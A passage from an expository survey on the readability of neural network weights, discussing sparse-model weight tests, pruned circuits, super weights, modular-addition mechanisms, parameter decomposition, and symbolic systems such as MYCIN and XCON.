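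Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison between sparse and dense, since both were trained on the same stories. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say they have the same architecture, but Drori's post lists a dense model 128 units wide and sparse ones at least 1,024 wide, so the two probably differ in width as well as sparsity.

Removing one weight from a dense model also tends to change the loss very little. In the sparse models, a fair number of weights change the loss by at least 0.0001 when removed, and about a quarter of these pass the strict test. Hardly any weights in the dense models have so large an effect. Measurement noise swamps effects below about 0.000001, so no condition can get a reliable score for those weights. A dense model's low pass rate therefore reflects both weights that have no short description and weights whose effect is too small to test.

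Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also argue that the zeros count as explained, because a weight of zero contributes nothing. By that count, with 99 per cent of the weights at zero and 15 per cent of the rest passing, more than 99 per cent have an explanation. Knowing that two units have no connection is useful, but everything the model does comes from the remaining 1 per cent of its weights, and most of those failed.

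### A hidden unit that responds to numbers

One hidden unit in the Python model responds mainly to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, few enough to examine one at a time, and the test produced a separate condition for each. Some weights matter at one-digit numbers, others at two-digit or three-digit numbers, and the rest at numbers in general or in other contexts. Someone who looked only at the unit's output would call it a digit detector, which is correct but leaves out that its weights matter in different contexts.

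A unit in Drori's sparse model has a more complicated set of weights. Its output is high at verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects:

| Weights | When they matter |
|---|---|
| 6 | Verbs of speech, such as "said" and "shouted" (these raise the unit's output) |
| 3 | Mostly verbs of thinking, such as "thought" and "believed" (these lower it) |
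| 1 | "Would" and "could" (this lowers it) |
| 7 | Commas and full stops |
| 3 | Narrower cases, such as the word "as" |

Verbs of thinking and verbs of speech appear in similar places in a story, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that the model represents the two in partly the same way. The negative weights then stop verbs of thinking from switching the unit on. Not all 20 descriptions pass; the one for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

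These weights come much closer to having individual meanings than those of the two-of-three perceptron, because each has a condition that people can check on new text. But they have to run the whole model to find that condition, because they can't read it from the weight's value.

### What a passing score leaves open

The test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. For the "import" weight, the condition identifies the positions where removing the weight makes predictions worse, but not what the weight adds there or how later layers use it. This is like knowing that a line in the referee program matters only when the second referee approves, without knowing whether the line adds or subtracts 1.

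Most of the Python conditions check a single token, and the longer ones rarely check more than two or three neighbours. Such conditions cannot easily express "this phrase refers to a person" or track something over a long passage. One weight in the Python model keeps it from closing a string too early, and the weight's effect depends on whether a string is open. This weight failed the test when conditions could use only the current token, with a best score of −0.98, but passed with a best score of 0.83 when they could also use up to eight previous tokens.

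The share of weights that pass also depends heavily on which model writes the conditions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used Gemini 3 Flash for their main results and repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The share differed by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four tested networks stayed in the same order, so the ordering of sparse and dense models is much better supported than any particular percentage. Because stronger writing models produced higher rates, a failed weight may have a short description that the writing model did not find.

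The new passages came from the same kind of text as the old ones, so a condition that passed might still fail on other kinds of text. The Python model's original training data are not public, so even the ordinary text used for that model was a substitute.

### Small circuits and whether they are faithful

Gao and colleagues studied groups of weights rather than single ones. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each task. They called this part a circuit and found it by pruning, a process that learns which units and channels to keep and freezes the rest at their average values. On average, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall loss.

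The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One hidden unit is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. An attention component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. In words, the rule is "find the opening mark and close with the same kind".

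Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model write too few closing brackets, while stray open brackets in a comment should make it write too many. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions and found both errors. The long-list error occurred in the full model, not just the pruned circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability.

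Drori repeated the main experiment on small language models trained on English stories and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, though the result was less clear on one of the three tasks. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori argues from four kinds of evidence that a pruned circuit can be easy to read and still misrepresent what the full model does.

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. It was right more than 95 per cent of the time with about 30 nodes (units or channels), compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".
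- In the full model, an attention component looks back to the name in order to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same component spreads its attention evenly over all the words.
- Some nodes changed their roles. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit. Another detected questions only after pruning.
- Some circuits gave wrong answers where the full model was right. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned using only pairs of opposite sex, so "choose the sex that the second person is not" worked just as well. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these had learned the wrong rule. They failed when both people were of the same sex, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those cases.

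The last result is especially damaging because those circuits do well on the task used to find them. Someone who read the rule from one of them would confidently predict mistakes the model does not make.

In an important difference from Gao and colleagues, Drori set the discarded nodes to zero instead of to their average values, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori concedes that average values might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. In the comments under the post, one reader praised the work but was surprised by the difference in size, having generally found that average values gave smaller circuits. Another had seen similar problems with parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts. That reader proposed letting an adversary switch back on whichever discarded nodes would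 do the most damage, since a faithful circuit should keep working whatever the adversary chooses.

Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. They found it much harder to pass a stricter test, which replaces each discarded node's value with values from other texts instead of a fixed average. They did confirm that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly harms its performance on the task. Together with the correct predictions about brackets, this is good evidence for some of their circuits, but it does not guarantee that the next circuit found by pruning will be faithful. Drori concludes that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising.

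The objection applies only indirectly to the test of single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switch one weight on and off and leave the rest of the model intact, so they never create a pruned network in which parts can change roles. But if two weights do the same job, removing either one may change very little, so both may look unimportant in their test.

### Single weights that a model cannot lose

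In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that, in a few dense models, removing a single weight can leave the model unable to produce sensible text and raise its perplexity a thousandfold. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

Size alone does not identify these "super weights". Llama-7B has about 7 billion parameters and one super weight, according to *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of the research. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, harmed the model only slightly. Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for the huge internal signals they produce, which takes a single run of the model. Such a signal persists through the later layers regardless of the input text and makes very common words, such as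 "the", less likely. Without the super weight, these words become more likely and the words that carry the content become less likely.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B (about 1.3 billion parameters), setting two weights to zero raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In five other models, they removed two of the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but they chose those weights by size, not by the signals the weights produce. The result confirms that size is a poor guide, but those models may still have super weights elsewhere.

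A weight can be important without meaning anything a reader could put into words. In the two-of-three perceptron, setting the bias to 0 changes three of the eight decisions, while setting any one weight to 0 changes only two. By this measure the bias is the most important number, but it sets the level that every sum has to exceed and does not stand for a referee or anything else about the paper. A super weight's influence on common words is similarly general. If its effect is spread across most positions in a text, a condition limited to half of them is unlikely to pass the test of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim.

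The "import" weight is the opposite case. Removing it changes the loss by only 0.00042, but its one-line condition accounts for almost all of that change.

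## Finding larger readable parts in a network's weights

Weights that mean little alone may make sense in groups, as the 24 weights into the nationality unit of Hinton's family-tree network did. Most weights in a language model fail Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test, but someone who thinks networks are readable can argue that a single weight is the wrong thing to read. They then need a way to find the right groups, and the clearest success is a small network that learned to add.

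### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 17. Each number was a separate token, with nothing to indicate its size. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these, then began to answer the remaining pairs correctly after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

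The trained weights place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, much as a clock does with hours. On one of the network's circles, each number is 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6 degrees, past the one before it. Ignoring complete turns, 70 is at 242.1 degrees and 60 is at 156.1 degrees. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is 38.2 degrees after subtracting a full turn, and 17 is also at 38.2 degrees.

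The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, so it adds angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 70 and 60, this is (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The output weights then score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, which is 1 for the correct answer.

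One circle is not enough to pick out the answer reliably. On the circle above, 25 is only 3.2 degrees away from 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, three of the candidates for 70 + 60 score as follows:

| Candidate | Step 14 | Step 35 | Step 41 | Step 42 | Step 52 | Total |
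|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Much of the evidence for this account comes from the weights. The map from the network's 512 hidden units to its 113 possible answers contains 57,856 numbers. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from ten wave patterns, a sine and a cosine for each circle, with an error below 0.55 per cent of the map's overall size. The identity also requires the hidden layer to supply the product of the cosines and the product of the sines in equal amounts with opposite signs. For the first circle, the measured amounts were 44.6 and −43.6.

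Ablation also supported the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that the output weights read from the hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

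This network is a strong counterexample to the claim that learned weights can't be read. None of the 57,856 numbers would have revealed the method alone, but together they form a pattern that a mathematician can recognise and test. The researchers had to supply the trigonometry, and they report that the analysis took a great deal of manual work. They also knew in advance exactly what the network was computing. "Add, and subtract 113 if necessary" is a much shorter rule that anyone could have guessed from the answers, but the weights show how the network gets those answers.

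### Different methods for the same sums

Another network can learn the same sums by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. In networks whose attention stayed constant, the researchers found another method, the Pizza.

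The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1 modulo 12. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 12:30 to 6:30, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 should give 8, and 2 and 8 should give 10, but both midpoints are at the centre. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8 per cent of the sums, and three circles together did so for 91.4 per cent.

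The Pizza method, unlike the Clock method, should give the correct answer a lower score when the two inputs are nearly opposite, since their midpoint is then close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention but not in the one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks used several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others used neither method.

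As with the two XOR networks, correct answers alone do not show which method a network uses. A correct reading of one network may therefore be wrong for another, even if both learned from the same examples.

Later work disputes how different the methods are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that both kinds of network arrange their internal states in shapes of the same class, some with fewer dimensions than others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both methods as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Both kinds of network combine rough evidence from several circles, so a common description is reasonable. But predicting which sums a network is most likely to get wrong still requires knowing whether it multiplies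 or averages.

### Why one matrix has many decompositions

Nanda and colleagues could look for waves because they had reason to expect them from the task. Nobody has a list of parts to expect in a language model. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find the parts automatically by writing a network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

The usual piece is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the input points in one direction, v, and outputs that amount in another direction, u. The weight in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ.

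Every matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways. Take a matrix that copies two inputs to two outputs:

```
| 1  0 |     | 1  0 |     | 0  0 |
| 0  1 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  | 0  1 |

| 1  0 |     | 1/2  1/2 |     |  1/2  −1/2 |
| 0  1 |  =  | 1/2  1/2 |  +  | −1/2   1/2 |
```

In the first split, each piece copies one input. In the second, one piece handles what the two inputs have in common and the other handles their difference. Both splits add up to the same matrix, so we cannot tell from the weights which one is right.

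The inputs can help us choose between the splits. If they are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split uses only one piece per input, while the second always uses both. If they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second split uses one piece and the first uses both. Preferring fewer pieces per input therefore selects a different split depending on the data.

That preference can also favor pieces that reveal nothing about the network. For example, if a network has a single weight of 1 and there are three training inputs, someone could write the weight as 1 + 1 + 1 − 2, assign a different 1 to each input and treat the other pieces as unnecessary for that input. Each input would then need just one piece, and the output would always be correct, but the pieces would amount to a list of the training inputs. A stricter requirement, that the output stay the same whichever combination of unnecessary pieces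 someone removes, rules this out. If just one unnecessary piece remains, the weight becomes 2 or −1 instead of 1.

### Choosing the removals that do most harm

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, turned this requirement into a training method, adversarial parameter decomposition. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. A remainder makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps the remainder small.
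2. Train a second network to estimate how necessary each part is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (indispensable).
3. Weaken or remove the unnecessary parts, run the model and compare its predictions with those of the original.
4. Choose some of these removals at random. Choose others by searching for the combination that changes the predictions most.
5. Adjust the parts and the second network so that the predictions change less and fewer parts are necessary at each token. A further penalty on parts that are necessary very often discourages the method from packing unrelated jobs into one part.

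Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the weights that convert tokens to and from internal signals. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 were necessary at each token.

The number of parts in use hardly depended on how many the method was allowed. In a separate test, Bushnaq and colleagues varied this limit from half to four times the original number, and the number of parts active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They ran the same test on transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a model's layers with only a few units active at a time. Larger transcoders used nearly all their units, often by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones. The stable count suggests that the method finds structure already present in the weights, but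 it is not conclusive because the same penalties shaped every run.

Decomposition reduces the number of things to name much more than it reduces the amount of learned numbers. Each part of an attention matrix in this model has 1,536 numbers, and each part of the larger matrices has 3,840. The 9,972 parts therefore contain at least 15 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. A reader has to rely on labels that summarise when each part matters.

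### Parts that people can label

One part in an attention layer responds to forms of "to be" and related verbs, such as "seems" and "remain", but it usually affects the model's predictions only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "there is". Attention compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens and copies information from the tokens whose keys match. The verb part contributes to queries, and Bushnaq and colleagues found two parts that supply matching keys, one responding to "it" and the other mainly to "there".

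Together, the parts for "it" and for verbs detect phrases such as "it is". The label also helps to explain some of their mistakes. The parts can match a verb late in a passage with an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence, because they do not detect whether the two words belong together.

Another pair of parts directs attention to the most recent tokens. Its weights are spread over several of the layer's heads, the units into which designers divide an attention layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

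To check many labels at once, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection. A language model is given several passages in which a part is active and one in which it is not, and must pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The parts scored about as well as transcoders trained to imitate single layers, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. The researchers got these results only after discarding all estimates of necessity below 0.1, which improved the scores dramatically. They argue that the cutoff is fair because such weak estimates contribute almost nothing to the model's performance.

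Researchers can also use labels to guide changes to a model. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They kept the direction this part reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

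The edit had the predicted effect, which is good evidence that the label is correct. It is less impressive as a way of editing models. For comparison, the researchers trained small add-ons to the same matrix. An add-on trained on 947 examples balanced changing emoticons and leaving other text alone better than the hand edit did. One trained on only ten examples did better than the hand edit on tokens near the emoticon but worse on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately picked an easy case.

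### When unnecessary parts turn out to matter

The parts reproduce the original model imperfectly. The original model's loss is 2.71, and using only the parts marked as necessary raises it to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after about 12 per cent of its training.

A harder test looks for damaging combinations of removals among the parts marked as unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions diverged from the original model's, where 0 means identical probabilities:

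| Steps of searching for harmful removals | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability could diverge by at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, removing the supposedly irrelevant parts makes the predictions worse than guessing uniformly.

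This matters when combining explanations. If one set of parts explains one sentence and a different set explains another, an account of both sentences has to include both sets, which works only if the extra parts do not disturb either prediction. The parts need not survive every possible attack, because in a network with superposition an adversary can add up many tiny overlaps between features that would never combine in ordinary use. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much resistance is enough, but they expect better methods to achieve substantially more than theirs.

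### Using internal activity to choose the parts

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use a model's internal activity to address the ambiguity of decompositions. They argue that the weights alone do not show which parts the model uses. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, learns features of the activity and parts of the weights together. Each feature has its own rank-one part, which is on exactly when the feature is present.

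The features are trained to reconstruct the model's internal activity, and the parts that are on are trained to reproduce the output of the weight matrix, with an average of 32 on at a time. Larger models are more manageable with this method because it uses the matrix's output directly and does not have to follow every change through the later layers to the final prediction.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three language models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They also reran adversarial decomposition on the same matrices and tried a version of the transcoder that they treat as a decomposition of the weights. These are the intruder-detection scores, where guessing gives 0.20:

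| Model | Activation-supported | Transcoder version | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

They then deleted the parts most closely tied to chosen features and measured how much those features changed relative to all the others. On Qwen-3-8B, deletions targeting one feature were 6.7 times as selective as random deletions, and those targeting several were 11.1 times as selective. Adversarial decomposition did no better than random. Even in the best single-feature edits, the chosen feature changed only about 5 per cent as much as the others did.

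The results show that researchers can find labelled parts in a much larger model than the one Bushnaq and colleagues studied. But they cover only one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, and the adversarial method's poor scores come from a rival team's rerun. The new method also drops two of the adversarial method's requirements, that the parts add up to the original weights and that they survive harmful removals, because these had mixed or harmful effects in Cao and colleagues' tests. A high intruder score means that the passages that activate a part have something in common, but the network may still divide the work differently.

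Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They used these parts to re-examine a known mechanism by which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some parts respond to repeated names and feed a later attention head, which helps the model avoid predicting the repeated name. Deleting one pair of parts from that head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. Other parts were too coarse for a full explanation. For instance, one responds to any token that follows a name, although the mechanism depends on which name it was.

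### From labelled parts to a rule

Labeling the parts does not explain how they combine to produce an answer, so Bushnaq and colleagues traced how information flows between them for a few predictions. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the parts behind this prediction in two ways.

When the researchers required only that the chosen parts be sufficient to produce the answer by themselves, six were enough. Four carry information from "princess" to the position of "lost", where it favours a female pronoun. The other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun of the right kind. This looks like a short, sensible rule, but it leaves out everything the model uses to suppress competing answers. With these six parts alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, well above the full model's. When the researchers turned some of the discarded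 parts back on in the most harmful combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. Drori's pruned circuits misled readers in a similar way.

When Bushnaq and colleagues required the prediction to withstand harmful combinations, the search kept 150 parts. Even these did not capture everything, since the probability could still fall to 0.443. They did not try to explain all 150. For the sentence "The prince lost his crown", the same search kept 160 parts, 95 of which it also kept at the same positions for the sentence about the princess. Understanding a part once can therefore help with more than one prediction.

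The diagrams connecting these parts show how strongly each one influenced the next in a particular sentence, but they don't give the formula for computing one part's output from the others. Nobody can therefore work out the model's prediction from a diagram without running the model. Someone reading the referee program can work out its decision by hand, even for papers it has never judged. In the princess example, people can check many of the labels against new text, but they can't yet replace the 150 parts with a rule for when the model will write "her".

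## How readable explicit symbolic programs are

The referee program from the first section is very easy to read, but it has only five lines. Programs that do difficult work are a fairer comparison with trained networks, and people reading them have run into problems that do not arise in the five-line program.

The parts of a symbolic program have names, and a person can inspect, edit or delete one rule at a time. Many symbolic programs can also produce a trace, which is a record of the steps that led to an answer.

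Suppose the journal's editor writes the two-of-three policy as three rules, one for each pair of referees, and then decides that approval from the first and second should no longer be enough. In the program, the editor deletes the rule for that pair and keeps the other two. In the trained perceptron, with weights (1, 1, 1) and bias −1, the editor cannot get this effect by changing only one number. The editor could halve the first two weights, or raise the third weight to 2 and lower the bias to −2. The second method changes the weight of the only referee not in the deleted rule.

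### The General Problem Solver

Mitchell's example of a symbolic program is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began to develop in 1957. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for a move that reduces it. If that move is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal.

In one puzzle for the program, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. Cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The program describes each situation with named lists of who is on the left bank and who is on the right. The boat can make its first crossing with five different loads:

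| In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missionary | 2 missionaries, 3 cannibals | 1 missionary | No |
| 2 missionaries | 1 missionary, 3 cannibals | 2 missionaries | No |
| 1 cannibal | 3 missionaries, 2 cannibals | 1 cannibal | Yes |
| 2 cannibals | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal | 2 cannibals | Yes |
| 1 of each | 2 missionaries, 2 cannibals | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal | Yes |

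Anyone who knows the puzzle can check these lines. A trace can also explain a move that looks like a mistake. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and the sixth brings a missionary and a cannibal back to the left bank, so that four people are there instead of two. Just before this crossing, each bank has equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals, and the boat is on the right. A list of the alternatives shows that three of the other four loads would break the rule, and the fourth would undo the previous crossing.

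### A MYCIN rule and its explanation

MYCIN, a symbolic program that researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules, which the researchers wrote with medical experts.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how a doctor could question the program. In their example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints Rule 037, which in slightly simpler words is:

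```
If    the organism is gram-negative (a staining result),
      and it is rod-shaped,
      and it can grow with or without oxygen,
      and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
then  there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is one of the Enterobacteriaceae,
      and weak evidence (0.1) that it is Pseudomonas aeruginosa.
```

The printout lists the first three conditions as already established and the last as still open, which is why MYCIN asked the question. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the rule that will use the bacterial family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW and the number of a condition to see how it was established. MYCIN cites Rule 027 for the oxygen condition and the doctor's answer to question 11 for the staining result.

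MYCIN produces these replies from a record called the history tree. Each point in the tree is a goal, with a list of the rules the program tried for it and whether they succeeded. WHY moves up the tree to the goal that an answer will serve, and HOW moves down to the facts that support a conclusion. The researchers built all the rules from about 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template, so the program can translate any new rule that uses the same functions.

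MYCIN shows the doctor a translation of the rule it is using, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another does not apply. A doctor who disagrees with Rule 037 can see exactly what to dispute.

### Numbers inside the rules

The 0.8 in Rule 037 is a certainty factor, a number that experts chose to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. MYCIN multiplies it by the certainty of the least certain condition. In the example, the condition that the organism can grow with or without oxygen has a certainty of 0.8. If the other conditions are certain, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

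Several rules can support the same conclusion. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, William Clancey discusses two rules for bacterial meningitis that point to *E. coli*. One gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4 if the patient is taking steroids, and the other gives it 0.2 if the patient is an alcoholic. When both apply, MYCIN multiplies the second factor by the doubt remaining after the first and adds the result to the first, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52.

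If the rules' own conditions are certain and all the evidence favours *E. coli*, a perceptron with one input per rule can give the same result as MYCIN on whether to count *E. coli* as a cause. The final doubt, 0.48, is the product of the doubts that the two rules leave separately, 0.6 and 0.8. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which each rule has a weight of −ln(1 − its factor), or 0.51 for steroids and 0.22 for alcoholism. MYCIN treats a condition as true if its certainty exceeds 0.2, which is the same as this sum exceeding a threshold of 0.22.

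The experts' numbers are not easy to interpret either. According to Clancey, the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix probability with a judgement of harms and benefits. An expert may have chosen 0.4 because *E. coli* is common in such patients, or because overlooking it would be dangerous. A reader can't tell from the number how much each consideration contributed. But the rule's conditions have names, so the reader at least knows when the number applies.

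### Reasons the rules leave out

Clancey found further gaps in MYCIN's rules when he tried to teach medical students with them through a program called GUIDON. The students could see which rule applied but often could not learn why it was right. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN contains none of this information.

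Someone can follow MYCIN's rule correctly without knowing that tetracycline can discolour children's teeth, but the reason matters in unusual cases. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline would cure it, a doctor who knows the reason can decide to accept the discoloured teeth. The rule alone gives no basis for that decision. The blood-marker perceptron's weights likewise omit the reason for subtracting 4.

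The purpose of some conditions in MYCIN's rules is not clear from their wording. The alcoholism rule applies only to patients over 17 because its writers assumed that children are not alcoholics and wanted to avoid a pointless question. Since this condition has the same format as conditions with real medical content, a reader might instead infer that age affects which bacteria cause meningitis.

The order of MYCIN's questions is also hard to explain. Within a rule, the authors chose the order of the conditions, so the program checks for meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial. This strategy is sensible, but the authors did not record it. The order of the rules themselves depends only on when someone entered them. MYCIN asks about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroid rule is number 543. There is no medical reason for this order, just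 as nothing about the referees explains why the perceptron trained on the reversed examples gave the first referee half the weight of the others.

When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, many could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Justifications also have no natural stopping point. Justifying the tetracycline rule leads to the drug's effect on bones and teeth, then to the chemistry of binding, and eventually to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey's answer is that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, such as the wish to avoid black teeth, which most people need no further reason to accept.

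Reorganising MYCIN's rules for a new program, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with the original authors. Even the names in the rules had become less reliable. "Significance", for example, had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. MYCIN could still give correct advice, because each rule worked as long as its author had linked the data to the right term. The named units in Towell and Shavlik's networks could similarly stop matching their names.

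A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to see the missing explanations as design rationales written after the fact, rather than as objective proof that a rule is correct. They help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it. Comments and documentation serve the same purpose for a program, which can run without them.

He could read the rules of the program he criticized, so he could point to the age condition and learn its purpose by asking its author. No one wrote the weight on a pixel in the 8 detector, so a reader has no author to ask about it.

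### A program with 6,200 rules

MYCIN's rules were few enough for a small group to know well. The configuration program R1, later called XCON, became much larger. It checked customers' orders for VAX-11 computers, added missing parts and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. According to McDermott (1981), in *R1*, a typical system had about 90 components, and the manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation, had used the program regularly since January 1980. At that time it had about 750 rules.

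*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years. About half of the rules changed every year, or more than eight a day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder and harder to change. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to write a successor in it.

A rule in such a program takes effect when its conditions hold, and other rules can change whether they hold. Anyone who edits a rule therefore needs to know which others depend on it. There are about 281,000 pairs among 750 rules and about 19 million among 6,200, and a maintainer has to find the minority that interact. The product knowledge was too much for one person, so Digital grouped the rules into modules that different people could specialise in.

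XCON is good evidence that readable rules can add up to a program that is hard to understand as a whole, but weaker evidence that large symbolic programs are as opaque as networks. Many of its rules had to change however well people understood them, because Digital's products changed. The maintainers also revised roughly 3,100 rules a year and kept the program working, which nobody could do by editing individual weights in a large network. They would have retrained a network on new orders instead, which might have been less work but would not have required anyone to understand its weights.

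### Whether rules can describe a network exactly

Although XCON became confusing, each of its steps applied a rule that someone had written. In the late 1980s, cognitive scientists disagreed about whether a trained network could also be described in terms of rules. The debate was mainly about the human mind, which connectionists wanted to model with networks, but the arguments are also relevant to how to read weights.

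A rule can describe a device that contains no written rule. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below the chosen setting. The thermostat contains no text, but the rule accurately predicts its behaviour. Touretzky points out that a single-unit network can do the same job. A perceptron can do it with a weight of −1 on the temperature, a weight of 1 on the setting and a bias of 0.

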